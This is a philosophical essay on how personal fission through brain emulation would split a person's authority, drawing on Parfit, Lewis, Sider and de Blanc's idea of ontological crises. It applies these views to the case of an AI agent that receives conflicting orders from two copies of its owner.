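# Dividing a person's authority among copies, and whom an AI should obey

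## One person, two claimants and one AI

In the philosophy of personal identity, fission is the case in which two or more people each continue the mental life of one earlier person, with the same memories, plans, character and attachments. The later people are that person's copies. No human has gone through fission. Philosophers use the case to test ideas about what makes someone the same person over time. Writers on future technology treat it as a practical problem, because a mind that ran as software could presumably be copied like other software.

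Part of the practical problem is authority, the standing to give binding orders, own things, consent, refuse or vote as a given person. After fission, two people can each sincerely claim all of the original person's authority. This is especially difficult if the original person had an AI system acting on their behalf. An AI's principal is a person whose instructions and interests it has the job of serving. An AI that had one principal could then have two, who want opposite things and have the same grounds for expecting obedience.

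### How one person could become two

One route to fission is emulation, in which a computer model of a particular human brain behaves as that person would. The economist Robin Hanson describes the idea in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), using the older term "upload". Engineers would first learn how small units of the brain, such as synapses or cells, change state as they interact. They would then record the state and connections of every unit in one brain and run the whole as a program. They would not need to know how the person thinks. Hanson compares this to porting software, where a programmer moves a program to a new machine without understanding what it does. Once an emulation is running, a technician could copy its state into a second computer while the first carries on. The two minds would be identical at first and would begin to diverge as soon as their experiences differed.

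*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from emulation, which matches them by reproducing the internal causes. It gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. The distinction matters for authority because a chatbot that only imitates a woman's prose style has no better claim to her savings than a human impressionist has.

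Human brain emulation is a long way off: the largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped down to the synapse is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the whole, and Zanichelli and colleagues count only 104 fully proofread neurons in it. Researchers have not managed to emulate even the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose wiring diagram is complete, as Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on digital brains, points out in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*

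### Ada, A and B

Ada has $1.2 million in savings, a house worth $600,000 and one vote in public elections. She also has an AI agent that can pay money out of her accounts, put her property on the market and sign contracts in her name. Its governing instruction is to obey Ada.

Mapping a brain at the level of synapses destroys it, at least with present methods. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each one. Suppose Ada is scanned this way without leaving directions about what should happen next, and the laboratory starts the resulting file on two machines in the same second. Two people wake up, A and B. Each remembers buying the house and setting up the agent. A wants to start over somewhere else and orders the agent to sell the house, but B cannot bear to lose it and orders the agent to keep it. The agent receives both orders on the same morning.

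Ada's old body no longer exists, so neither A nor B has it. If the scan had spared the body, or if the laboratory had run one emulation for a year and then copied it, the person with the older body or hardware would be the original and could claim seniority. Hanson describes an uploaded contract lawyer considering an offer to pay for a copy of her. He supposes "for simplicity" that the original will keep her spouse, her job and every unique possession, while the copy starts from scratch. The lawyer can consider those terms before accepting them, but Ada accepted no terms, and A and B started out with no difference between them on which to base any.

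The example also assumes that A and B are people who can hold rights. Some readers will doubt that an emulation feels anything, as Hanson concedes, but this doubt applies equally to A and B, so it favors neither. It would matter much more in a dispute between an emulation and a living human original.

A and B are both telling the truth about who they are, so this isn't a problem of fraud either. When two callers claim to be the same customer, a bank assumes that one of them is lying and asks questions to find out which. That wouldn't work with A and B, because they know the same passwords and remember the same past.

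### The parts of authority

In the quarrel over the house, being "in charge" covers several powers that Ada happened to hold together, and fission disrupts each of them differently.

| Part of authority | What Ada had | What becomes unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The savings and the house, with the right to use or sell them | Who owns what, and whether a thing that does not divide must go to one copy |
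| Command | The right to direct the agent | Whose order the agent carries out when it cannot carry out both |
| Consent | The right to permit what others do to her body, mind or private data | Whether one copy can give permission that affects the other |
| Veto | The right to stop something that others propose | Whether one copy's refusal is enough |
| Vote | One ballot in each election | Whether there are now two ballots, one to share, or one for a single copy |
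| Standing orders | Instructions from before the split that are still in force | Who can cancel them, and whom the word "me" in them picks out |

Different people can hold these powers in ordinary life too. A trustee commands money that belongs to someone else, and a tenant can refuse entry to a flat they don't own. So a settlement between A and B could give them equal ownership but let only one of them command the agent, or give them equal command but leave ownership with one.

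A rule that works well for one part of a person's authority can be useless or harmful for another. Equal division suits the savings, because the agent can give A and B exactly $600,000 each. It doesn't work for the vote, because an election office has no procedure for half a ballot. Dividing consent equally would be harmful. Suppose A wants an engineer to delete a painful memory from A's own mind. If the copies held equal shares of consent, B could block a change to a mind that is not B's. The obvious rule for consent is that each copy decides for itself, but that rule can't settle who gets a house they both claim.

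Rules about signatures can favor one copy even when they look neutral. If the agent may sell only when both copies agree, B wins the dispute over the house by doing nothing, because keeping a house requires no signature. If either copy may act alone, A wins as soon as a buyer turns up, because B cannot easily undo a completed sale. Paying the electricity bill on one signature does no harm, whereas requiring two could get the power cut off because of an unrelated quarrel.

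Standing orders add a further complication because they were written when there was only one person. Ada's instruction to insure the house every year still makes sense after the split, at least until someone sells it. But her instruction to "keep $20,000 free for me in case of emergency" might now mean $20,000 in total or $20,000 for each claimant, and both readings fit her words.

### Why "obey Ada" stops working

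Ada alone might have ordered a sale on Monday and cancelled it on Tuesday. The agent would have followed Tuesday's order, and rightly, because she had changed her mind. The rule that the latest order wins depends on that change of mind. When A writes at nine o'clock and B contradicts the order at five past, B's message is later, but A has not changed A's mind. An agent that always followed the latest message would have to reverse itself again when A wrote back at ten past, and whether the house was sold would depend on who had written last before the buyer signed.

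The clock rule assumes that the name "Ada" refers to exactly one person at any time. Without that assumption, the instruction has no good reading. If Ada no longer exists, the agent has no principal, which is odd when two people remember hiring it. If A and B are both Ada, obeying her means both selling the house and keeping it. Strict identity, the relation of being one and the same thing, also rules out this reading. If A and B were each identical to Ada, they would be identical to each other, yet A can be asleep while B is awake. If only one of them is Ada, some fact must favour that one, but the symmetrical example contains no such fact. This difficulty helped persuade the philosopher Derek Parfit that identity is not what matters in these cases.

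The agent lacks a way to apply its instruction to what it knows about A and B. Further investigation may not help, because the agent may already know everything about them, down to the last stored bit.

### A goal that no longer fits the world

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this kind of failure an ontological crisis. He considers an agent that plans with a model of its environment, which he calls its ontology, and whose goal refers to the states or objects in that model. If the agent replaces the model with a better one, the old goal may have no definite meaning in the new model, and the agent has to resolve this before it can plan. His example is an agent trained in classical physics whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model,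 in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, it can no longer tell which states satisfy its goal.

Many changes of model are harmless. People who learn what water consists of, for example, go on drinking it. A crisis arises when a goal depends on a feature that the new model lacks, as "obey Ada" depends on there being only one Ada.

De Blanc proposes to solve this by translating the agent's goal from its old model, O₀, to its new one, O₁. The goal is a function U that assigns a number to each state of O₀. He looks for a map φ from each state of O₁ to a state of O₀, or to several with different probabilities, so that the agent can score a new state by the old states it corresponds to. To choose φ, he pairs it with a map in the opposite direction and adjusts both until the two models' predictions about the effects of actions and the agent's observations, once translated,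 match as closely as possible.

De Blanc tried this on a toy case. An agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The best map from ten runs of his program matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one. It split the new middle place almost evenly between the two old inner places, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The right-hand end kept its value of 1 and every other place had a value of 0, which is what most people would have chosen.

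De Blanc does not discuss copied people, but his method extends to Ada. In the agent's old model, Ada either wants the house sold or wants it kept. The new model has four states, since A and B can each want either. The translation is easy when they agree, but when they disagree, φ must assign some probability *p* that the state counts as "Ada wants it sold". De Blanc requires φ to depend on the structure of the models and not on the states' labels. A and B differ only in what they want, so swapping their names cannot change *p*. This excludes the rule "do as A says", which would need *p* = 1 when only A wants to sell and *p* = 0 when only B does.

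If the agent's goal gives 1 for doing what Ada wants and 0 for anything else, selling scores *p* and keeping scores 1 − *p*. The two tie when *p* is one half. Any other value builds into the map a preference for or against selling that was never part of the instruction. In the corridor, the map was blurred at a place where nothing depended on the answer, but for Ada's agent it is blurred in exactly the states where the agent needs guidance. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc, and a better one may exist. A richer model might also record a real difference between the copies, such as an older body, which the map could then use. Whether that difference should determine which copy the agent obeys is a moral question that the translation cannot answer.

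Some goals avoid crises of this type. An agent whose goal refers only to its own inputs can change its picture of the world without changing the goal, because the inputs stay the same. "Obey whoever enters Ada's passphrase" is close to such a goal. It still applies after the fission, and both copies fit its description. De Blanc objects to such goals in general because the signal is only a proxy for what the designer cares about, and the passphrase was a good proxy for Ada while only one person knew it.

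Human values can fail in the same way. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola 2012) describes a hypothetical process opposite to fission, in which artificial connections between brains might improve communication or, at the extreme, merge several minds into one. In a separate comment, Kaj Sotala considered how copying and merging would affect the ideal of weighing everyone's views equally. Someone who holds that ideal has no ready answer when one person makes a huge number of copies, or when two minds with different values become one. Sotala added that the puzzle does not strictly require uploading, since anyone who regards the alternate personalities in dissociative identity disorder as genuine individuals must ask whether to count their wishes separately. He attributed the problem to the fact that many modern values assume minds cannot be divided, copied or merged.

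If everyone who exists now gets an equal vote, however they came to exist, Ada's successors could gain votes by copying themselves until there were two hundred of them just before an election. One could defend the rule by pointing out that identical twins each get a vote, but twins did not arrange to become two people. Hanson foresaw the difficulty in 1994, when he wrote that a world of copies would need "richer concepts of identity" and that "one man, one vote" might require substantial modification.

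## Parfit's division case and the claim it gives each copy

Ada's agent might know whom to obey if it knew what had become of Ada. Philosophers have mostly studied that question through a case about surgery. David Wiggins described it in 1967, and Parfit (1971) made it famous in *Personal Identity*. In it, surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a new body. Two people wake up, and both have his character and seem to remember his life.

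Parfit retold the case in 1984 under the name My Division, with himself as the patient and as one of three identical triplets. His body is fatally injured, as are his brothers' brains, so surgeons put half of his brain into each brother's body. The case assumes that a person would survive if surgeons moved their whole brain into another body, which most people accept after some thought, and that a person can survive the destruction of half their brain, which some people have. It seems to follow that the patient would survive if surgeons transplanted one half and destroyed the other, but it is puzzling what happens to him if they transplant both.

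Surgeons will probably never be able to divide the lower brain without damaging it. Parfit thought this did not matter, because the most troubling part of the case has already happened. Surgeons have treated epilepsy by cutting the nerve fibers that connect the two hemispheres, and the patients seemed to end up with two separate streams of consciousness.

In Ada's case, the two machines take the place of the two bodies. Everything below about what her agent should do applies the answers of Parfit and his critics, who were not writing about AI agents.

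### Ada survives as neither

Parfit objects to the view that Ada is gone and that A and B are two new people. He asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" If Ada would have survived with only one machine running, it is hard to see how running the second could kill her.

Speaks (2018), in *Personal identity and division*, presents the objection as a choice. You will die unless surgeons can transplant at least one of your hemispheres, and each transplant has a 0.6 chance of working. Trying both gives a 0.84 chance that at least one works. But if two successes count as your death, you survive only when exactly one works, which has a chance of 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. Someone who cared only about being identical with a later person should therefore refuse the second transplant and accept a 0.6 chance of survival, but almost nobody would choose that for themselves or for someone they loved.

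On this answer the agent has no living principal. It would presumably treat the house and savings as a dead woman's estate, and neither order about the house would have any force.

The usual defence of "neither" holds that a later person is Ada if that person continues her mental life and nobody else does. On this view, if the laboratory had started only one machine, A would have been Ada and would have kept all her powers. But A's authority would have been fragile, because a thief who stole the file and ran it in a locked room abroad could have ended it without touching A or the agent. Parfit discusses a principle of Bernard Williams's that helps explain the problem. It says we should assert an important judgement in one case and deny it in another only if the cases differ in an important way. A stranger running a copy elsewhere seems a poor reason for A to lose a house. Williams concluded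 that a later person must have the same body to be the same person, in which case even a lone emulation would not be Ada.

### Ada survives as one of them

If Ada is A or B, something must make her that one, but the two start out exactly alike. According to Moyer's *The Paradox of Fission* (2007), Roderick Chisholm accepted this answer anyway, holding that the person survives as one of the two and that we don't know which.

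Running the experiment would not settle which one is Ada, because A and B would each feel sure of being her and know that the other felt just as sure. A soul could make one of them Ada, since it might go to one machine and not the other. But as Speaks notes, both would still be psychologically continuous with Ada, which seems odd if the soul went with only one of them. The person without it would have all Ada's memories and plans but be wrong about having lived her life.

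On Chisholm's view, the agent has one principal, who is equally likely to be either copy. Selling the house and keeping it each have a one-half chance of obeying her. De Blanc's method produced a similar tie, but there the instruction had lost its definite meaning, whereas here it has one that the agent cannot discover.

An agent in that position still has some reason to wait, because a sale is hard to undo, and waiting happens to suit B. The agent could also divide the savings, which would guarantee that Ada receives $600,000. Paying everything to one copy would give her an even chance of $1.2 million or nothing.

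### Ada survives as both

Ada cannot be identical to two different people, so anyone who wants to say she is both A and B has to reinterpret the case. One way is to say that A and B, the two products of fission, are one person, a view Moyer attributes to Douglas Ehring.

Parfit did not think this absurd. He imagined being able to disconnect his hemispheres at will during a maths exam, try a different method with each half of his mind, and then reunite the halves to write up the better result. In each stream of consciousness he would be unaware of working on the other calculation, but afterwards he would remember doing both. It seems natural to say that one person did all the work. In 1971 he even thought that "two bodies and a divided mind" was the least unsatisfactory description of Wiggins's case, if surviving has to mean being identical with someone later.

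He still rejected it, because the exam involves one body and a quick reunion, whereas the people in Wiggins's case could live at opposite ends of the earth and fail to recognise each other if they met. He thought it would then be intolerable to deny that they were different people.

If Ehring is right, Ada's agent has one principal who contradicts herself. A human assistant with an undecided employer would wait for her to decide. But A and B don't share a train of thought in which to decide, so the agent could wait forever. The view also has an alarming consequence for consent. If A and B are one person, then when A permits someone to delete a memory from B's mind, Ada is agreeing to a change in her own mind, and B's protest counts only as hesitation.

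Another way to say "both" is to treat A and B as different people who together make up Ada, as the Pope's three crowns together make one crown. Parfit replies with an example he credits to Michael Woods, in which the two fight a duel. Ada would then be a third duellist, fighting on both sides, and if one copy died it would be hard to say whether the death was a murder, a suicide or both. An agent that accepted this view of Ada would presumably count an order as hers only if both copies gave it, so the house would stay unsold. In another version, from David Lewis, A and B both existed before the split and shared Ada's body.

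### Do people think one person can be in two places?

Parfit's objection to "both" relies partly on how we ordinarily think about persons, which psychologists can study. In *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, Weaver and Turri ran six online experiments with US residents to test whether people accept what they call the one-person-one-place rule. Participants read a story about a man named Derek and chose the best description of what happened. The last column gives the share who answered that Derek himself was the person in both places.

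| Experiment | Story | Participants | Chose "both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A teletransporter sends Derek to his wife on Venus and his mother on Mars | 100 | 70% |
| 2 | Surgeons put half of Derek's brain into each of two new bodies | 101 | 73% |
| 3 | Derek goes to two planets at once to fetch his clothes, or his children | 101 | 78% |
| 4 | The two visits last a second, an hour or a week | 154 | 80% |
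| 5 | The travellers gain or lose five pounds during a week's stay | 100 | 77% |
| 6 | A shorter story gives the exact time of each event | 100 | 70% |

About half the participants in experiments 1, 2 and 6 read a control story with only one traveller or patient, and the percentages exclude them. Their answers suggest that people were paying attention. In experiment 1, 86 percent of the control group chose the option that Derek hugged his wife and someone else hugged his mother.

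These results count against the claim that nobody would naturally describe one person as being in two places, but they are weaker evidence about a case like Ada's. Experiment 2 is closest to Parfit's case, and its results were less clear on other questions. Only 51 percent placed Derek in both recovery rooms when asked where he was. Average agreement that his wife and mother were hugging the same person was 3.82 on a scale from 1 to 6, not reliably above the midpoint of 3.5. The stories in experiments 3 to 6 end with a single man arriving home with both items, so they resemble the maths exam, where Parfit also thought there was one person. The two men do not come to want different things in any of the stories, whereas A and B disagree on the first morning. Weaver and Turri leave psychological change for later work.

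De Freitas and Rips (2024), in *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, doubt that people who answer "both" really believe one person can be two. They asked 103 people to imagine being teleported to two houses and experiencing both at once. Only 26 percent reported feeling like two consciousnesses. The others pictured a single viewpoint that flipped between the houses, merged them or watched them side by side. This shows a limit on imagination, but people can believe in things they can't picture, such as a fourth dimension, as De Freitas and Rips acknowledge.

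In another of their experiments, participants imagined that scientists had made a perfect copy of them while the original stayed alive. When the story did not describe the copy's point of view, 87 percent said that the original was them and only 13 percent said "both". Many people may therefore choose "both" when they have no reason to prefer either candidate, as with A and B. Even if everyone chose "both", Ada's agent would still have two incompatible orders.

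### Parfit's argument

Parfit's own solution was to stop treating the answers as rival possibilities. He compared the case to asking whether England was the same nation after 1066. Someone could know everything that happened in the Norman Conquest and still find no true answer, because the concept of a nation doesn't settle the matter. In the same way, the agent could know everything about A and B, and there would be no hidden fact about which one is Ada.

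Parfit (1993), in *The Indeterminacy of Identity*, adds that "neither" is still the best description. Picking one copy would be arbitrary, and "both" either breaks the logic of identity or distorts the concept of a person. Speaking of three different people is simplest. But he regards this as a convenient refinement of the concept, not a discovery about what happened.

"Neither" sounds like a death sentence only if survival requires identity. Parfit denied that identity is what matters in survival, meaning that it is not what gives people reason to care about a future life in the special way they care about their own. Applied to Ada, his argument has three steps:

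1. Identity is one-one. Ada cannot be identical with two different people.
2. What matters in survival need not be one-one. Ada's relation to A contains everything that matters, and so does her relation to B.
3. Therefore, identity is not what matters in survival.

The argument depends mainly on its second step. If only A had woken up, Ada would have had everything she could want from survival. B's existence doesn't change the relation between Ada and A, so that relation must still contain what matters. Parfit compares someone who regards division as death to a man who hears of a drug that would double his years of life and regards taking it as death. The only difference with division is that the extra years run at the same time.

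Parfit argues that Relation R is what matters. This relation is psychological connectedness and continuity with the right kind of cause. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as those between an experience and a later memory of it, or between an intention and the act that carries it out. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of such links. Ada at eighty might remember nothing she did at ten and still be continuous with the child, because each stage of her life was connected to the next.

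The surgical case differs from Ada's in that the transplanted halves are living brain tissue, whereas the scan destroyed Ada's brain and the laboratory built A and B from a record. Parfit believed that any cause of psychological continuity would be enough, but he stressed that the division case neither needs nor supports that claim. Someone could accept all three steps for brain halves and still insist that survival requires some of the old brain. That person would deny that A or B has what matters, but would have no reason to rank one above the other.

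### Gustafsson's objection and repair

Gustafsson (2017), in *The unimportance of being any future person*, argues that the three steps miss the claim that Parfit meant to refute. "Identity is what matters" can mean two things:

- On the strong reading, Ada has reason for self-interested concern about a particular future person if and only if she is identical with that person.
- On the weak reading, Ada has reason for such concern about someone at a future time if and only if she is identical with somebody who is alive then.

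Parfit's argument refutes the strong reading, because Ada has reason to care about both A and B and cannot be identical with both. But his wording suggests that his target was the weak reading, and Jens Johansson has pointed out a way to defend that one. Perhaps Ada is identical with one of the two, but it is indeterminate which. Somebody alive after the split would then be Ada, as the weak reading requires. This resembles Chisholm's answer, except that no hidden fact settles which one she is.

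To close the loophole, Gustafsson supposes that one of the two people outlives the other. With A as the survivor, the repaired argument runs as follows:

1. Before the split, Ada has reason to care about A as A will be after B's death. She would have had this reason if B had never existed, and B's having lived for a while cannot remove it.
2. Nobody else alive at that later time is Ada or gives her such a reason.
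3. If the weak reading is true, Ada must therefore be identical with the surviving A.
4. The surviving A is the same person as the younger A, who lived on in the ordinary way. So Ada is identical with A.
5. A and B are different people, so Ada is not identical with B.
6. But Ada was related to A and B in the same way, so it would be arbitrary for her to be A and not B. The weak reading is therefore false.

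A did differ from B by living longer, but if both lived for decades and A outlasted B by only a few moments, that difference hardly seems enough to settle who Ada was all along. Defenders of identity could also weaken their claim and hold that Ada has reason to care about anyone of whom it is not false that they are Ada. Gustafsson answers that this gives up the common-sense idea of concern for oneself.

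The repair matters for an agent that might wait to see which copy survives. If B dies, A may have a good claim to inherit whatever B had. But the agent cannot conclude that A was the true Ada all along and that B's earlier orders never counted.

### From survival to authority

If Parfit is right, Ada's two successors, A and B, have equal claims to be what she hoped to survive as. His argument does not establish that they have equal claims to her authority, because it concerns what Ada had reason to care about. She could care about each of them as much as she had cared about herself, but her agent cannot both sell and keep the one house.

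Ordinary practice already separates authority from Relation R. An executor can sell a dead woman's house without having any of her memories, and a woman who loses most of her memories to amnesia still owns her house. Parfit warned that several important questions presuppose identity and that we have to separate them from it one at a time. He did this for memory by defining quasi-memory, which works like memory except that the experience may have been someone else's. B can quasi-remember buying the house while leaving open whether B bought it. Ownership and command would need similar treatment, because quasi-remembering a purchase does not make anyone an owner.

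The step from equal survival to equal authority requires a further premise. Authority must pass to everyone who bears Relation R to the person who held it, and those who bear it to the same degree must have equal standing.

There is a reasonable case for this premise. Parfit argued that identity matters because it implies psychological continuity, so when continuity branches, we should give each branch the same importance. If Ada still owned her house because she was continuous with the woman who bought it, A and B can both claim it on the same grounds. And if people have authority so that they can carry out their own plans, both copies have a claim to Ada's authority, because both have her plans.

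The case against it starts from the formula Speaks uses to explain Parfit's view, that personal identity is R plus U (uniqueness). Losing U may matter little to Ada as far as survival is concerned. Authority seems to need uniqueness much more, because giving one person the final say over a house also helps prevent quarrels about it. Someone could therefore accept everything Parfit says about survival and still hold that authority passes only to a sole successor, or only to the people Ada named in advance.

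Public intuitions modestly support the premise. De Freitas and Rips told people a story in which Derek splits into two and his old body disappears. Asked who Derek was, 62 percent of one group answered "both". A second group was told that the two men went home to Derek's wife. Asked which of them could get into bed with her, 57 percent answered "both". The small drop suggests that most people would extend a personal privilege to both copies, at least when judging someone else's situation.

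In the first study in *Putting your money where your self is* (Woike, Collard and Hood, 2020), 704 people imagined that an accident was about to replace them with two successors, who would divide up their body, personality, memories, friends and possessions. Participants had to divide $100,000 in compensation between the two. An equal split was the most common choice, although on average people gave more to the successor who had their personality or their memories. Some participants said they were just being fair, so an equal split need not mean that they saw both successors as themselves.

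The premise also has the awkward consequence that two copies who start out equal may not stay equal, because connectedness comes in degrees and fades with time. Suppose that after ten years A has changed careers, friends and politics, while B still lives much as Ada did. If authority follows the strength of the relation, the agent should then give B's orders more weight, and each copy would have had a reason all along to avoid changing.

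## Lewis's overlapping persons and the orders given before the split

Parfit concluded that Ada could have everything that matters in survival without being identical to A or B. David Lewis (1983), in *Philosophical Papers*, agrees that Relation R is what matters, but he also wants to keep the ordinary belief that people who hope to survive hope to be someone who is alive later. His theory of persons tries to make both claims true. It oddly implies that A and B already existed when Ada gave her agent instructions, so every order from before the split came from two people.

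### Persons as sums of stages

Lewis thinks of a person as a sum of person-stages. A stage is a physical object that walks, talks and has beliefs, as a person does, but lasts only a short time. A person consists of stages much as a train consists of carriages. His theory uses two relations between stages:

- The R-relation is Parfit's Relation R, understood as a link between stages.
- The I-relation links two stages when some one person includes them both.

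Parfit argues that R can branch and identity cannot. Lewis replies that identity relates whole persons, whereas R relates stages, so R should be compared with the I-relation instead. He claims that R and I always link the same stages.

On this claim, a person is a maximal sum of stages that each bear R to every other, meaning that no further stage could be added without breaking that rule. Ada's stages from a single summer are not a person, because her stages from the rest of her life could be added.

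Let S be Ada's stage just before the scan, S₁ a stage of A afterwards and S₂ a stage of B. S bears R to both S₁ and S₂, because A and B each continue Ada's mental life. But S₁ does not bear R to S₂, because neither copy continues the other's life. The three stages therefore cannot all belong to one person. Leaving out the other stages of each life, they form two persons:

- C₁ = S + S₁, which is A
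- C₂ = S + S₂, which is B

Ada's life up to the scan is only a part of each sum, so there was no third person whose life ended at the scan. A and B shared one body and one mind until then, and "Ada" was a name for both of them.

Many philosophers reject stages and hold that a person is wholly present at every moment of their life. Lewis argues against them step by step. A person-stage could appear out of thin air and then vanish. Another, with matching qualities, could appear in the same place just as the first vanished. A whole world could consist of such stages and match ours in every local quality and causal relation. Lewis thinks nothing else could distinguish the two worlds, so ours must be a world of stages too. Someone who regards a person's persistence as a further fact will reject that last premise, and Lewis did not expect to convince such people.

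### One person or two?

Only one person seems to have lain down in the scanner. Lewis accounts for this with tensed identity, under which two persons are identical at a time if they share their stage at that time. A and B shared a stage yesterday, so they were identical then, though they are not identical today. Someone who says that one person entered the laboratory yesterday is counting by identity-yesterday, and so counts A and B as one.

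Lewis compares counting persons before the split to counting roads that merge. In the lecture notes *Lewis and multiple occupancy* (1999), Route 5 and the Rutherford B. Hayes Parkway share a stretch of asphalt that a traveller has to cross. They are different roads, but it would be strange to tell the traveller that there are two roads to cross.

Sider (1996), in *All the World's a Stage*, agrees that "one" is a good answer but thinks it counts segments of road. If a single winding road crossed the path to a barn three times, the helpful answer would be "three". He also imagines sitting alone in a room when a caller tells him that two people are there. If the caller explained that the two count as one by identity at the present time, Sider would suspect double talk. Moyer defends tensed counting with the example of a statue and the clay it is made of. People say there is one object on the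 mantelpiece even when they know the clay is a week older than the statue. So people seem to count this way outside science fiction, but the example gives no reason to think that two *people* can coincide.

Ada's agent did not need to settle this before the scan. A and B gave the same orders in the same words, so obeying one meant obeying the other.

More strangely, the number of people giving those orders depended on what happened later. If the laboratory had started only one machine, there would have been one person all along. Roache (2010) builds an objection on this in *Fission, cohabitation, and the concern for future survival*. Two people share Ada's stages only if the split takes place, so neither can die before it. Ordinary people have no such guarantee, and a patient who fears dying in the scanner wants to know what will happen to a person who lacks it. Roache concludes that Lewis's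 sharers are too unlike ordinary people to show what matters in ordinary survival. A defender could say that each sharer might have existed without the split, but Roache points out that this reply depends on Lewis's controversial account of possibility.

### The wrong person

Parfit (1976), in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, accepts the theory for the sake of argument and asks what it implies if one copy dies early. Suppose A's machine fails permanently an hour after the split, while B lives for another forty years. S, A's stage before the scan, bears R to B's stages decades later. If R is what matters in survival, A has what matters, even though A lives for only an hour after the split. Lewis can correctly say that S and B's later stages are stages of the same person, but that person is B, and Parfit asks whether B is the wrong person.

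His objection distinguishes two conditions:

1. Stages bear R to one another if and only if they are stages of the same person.
2. For any stage of any person, the stages that bear R to it are all and only the stages of that very person.

Lewis's theory meets condition 1. Parfit argues that it must meet condition 2, because on the common-sense view, what matters in my survival is that some later stages should be stages of *me*. S₂ violates that condition, since it bears R to a stage of A but is not a stage of A. The two conditions are equivalent when nobody shares stages, which may explain why Lewis thought the weaker one was enough.

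Parfit also finds it odd to count two people before the split only because of what will happen afterwards. He compares this to saying that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945.

### What a shared stage can want

In his 1983 postscript, Lewis grants that if A had wanted A in particular to live for decades, that desire would go unsatisfied. But he denies that A could have had such a desire before the split. S does the thinking for both people, so any thought A has is also B's thought. A self-interested desire for A's survival would also have to be one for B's survival, and Lewis holds that one thought cannot be both.

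If Ada knows that the split is coming, the closest she can get to the usual desire is a plural one, which comes in two strengths:

- **Weak:** let at least one of us survive.
- **Strong:** let all of us survive.

Lewis thinks the weak desire captures what matters. If A dies after an hour, the strong desire is not satisfied for either A or B, because they shared it. Yet B, with forty years left to live, clearly has what people want from survival, so the strong desire cannot be the test. The weak desire is satisfied, and because A shared it too, A also got what A wanted.

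He supports this with an insurance scheme from a novel by Justin Leiber. A company records a client's mind from time to time and, after a fatal accident, plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. If a client makes a recording on Monday and dies on Wednesday, then on Lewis's theory the split happened on Monday. One person died on Wednesday, and another resumes from Monday with no memory of the last two days. Anyone who would be fairly satisfied with that policy mainly has the weak desire.

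If Ada does not expect to split, she thinks, "Let me survive." Lewis says that nothing can satisfy this desire, because it presupposes that A and B are one person. Her "me" fails to pick out one person, just as "the author" does when a book has two authors. But B does get what B wanted, so Lewis infers that Ada must also have had the weak plural desire, which he thinks everyone has, even though she never put it into words.

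Moyer objects that the same reasoning applies to much more than survival. If Ada believes she will visit London, or a friend hopes she will, each attitude would also need a plural counterpart that nobody has noticed.

Sider objects to inferring what matters to A from what A can want. A man in a coma cannot want anything, yet if he is going to wake up next year and be tortured, that is bad for him now. If B is tortured after the split while A sunbathes in Hawaii, then A had no reason beforehand to fear the torture for A's own sake, even if A could not then have had a thought about it separate from B's. This is a strong reply, and it revives Parfit's complaint about the wrong person.

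Roache describes another solution, from Eugene Mills, who holds that there are two exactly similar streams of consciousness before the split, and that each person's "me" refers to that person. A can then want A to survive. The drawback is that Ada's head would have contained a second stream of thought that she could never have detected.

### Two other accounts of "I"

Sider's own theory keeps stages but says that a person *is* a stage. When Ada speaks before the scan, there is one stage in the scanner and so one person, with no need for a special way of counting. Sider analyses the past and future tenses so that Ada, though a stage, can still have had a childhood. "Ada was once a girl" is true because an earlier stage, I-related to the present one, was a girl. The future tense works the same way, so before the split Ada can truthfully say, "I will be A, and I will be B," but not, "I will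 be both A and B," because no later stage is both.

The theory has trouble with counting people over a stretch of time. If stages are instantaneous, infinitely many of them sat in Ada's chair in the last hour, so Sider allows "person" to mean the whole series of stages in such contexts. He also thinks it plausible that the name of someone who has split no longer refers to anyone. The agent's instruction to obey Ada therefore has two readings. It could mean obeying the woman who gave it and whoever she will be, which would include both A and B, or it could mean obeying whoever is Ada on the day, in which case there is nobody to obey.

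Moyer thinks "I" refers to a branching person, whose life includes everything before the split and both branches after it. Lewis requires every stage of a person to bear the I-relation to every other stage, but Moyer requires only that each stage bear it to the one the speaker has in mind. Someone thinking of the woman in the scanner refers to Ada, who has two futures, while someone thinking of the person who wakes up on one particular machine refers to a person with only one future.

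On this view, "I will visit London" is true before the split if either copy goes. "I will not visit London" can mean either that neither copy will go or that at least one will not. So if only A goes, Ada can truthfully say both that she will visit London and, in the second sense, that she will not. Moyer avoids positing an extra person after the split by saying that Ada still exists then, but as two people instead of one.

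Moyer and Sider largely agree on what matters for interpreting Ada's orders. Both say she was one person whose "I" had a definite reference, and both let her future include whatever happens to either copy.

### Three standing orders

None of these philosophers discusses instructions to an agent, so what follows applies their theories to that case. In a slightly changed version of the story, the two machines are in separate rooms, A wakes in the left room and B in the right, and Ada leaves three orders before the scan.

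| Standing order | Overlapping persons | Stage view | Branching persons |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep my house for me" | "Me" picks out no one person, and the plural readings differ | Satisfied if either copy has the house | Satisfied if either copy has the house |
| "Give the house to whoever wakes in the left room" | A gets the house | A gets the house | A gets the house |
| "Obey only me" | Excludes strangers but does not choose between A and B | Excludes strangers but does not choose between A and B | Excludes strangers but does not choose between A and B |

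If the order given before the split was "Keep my house for me", then on Lewis's theory the agent has to replace "me" with something plural. The weak reading is "keep it for at least one of us", which the agent could satisfy by giving the house to B alone. The strong reading is "keep it for all of us", which requires A and B to share it.

Lewis's argument for the weak reading is much less convincing for a house than for survival. If B gets the house, B has what Ada wanted. By Lewis's reasoning, A must have it too, because A and B shared the wish. But A has no house, and it would be absurd for the agent to tell A that the order had succeeded for both of them. Parfit's objection that the wrong person gets what was wanted applies here.

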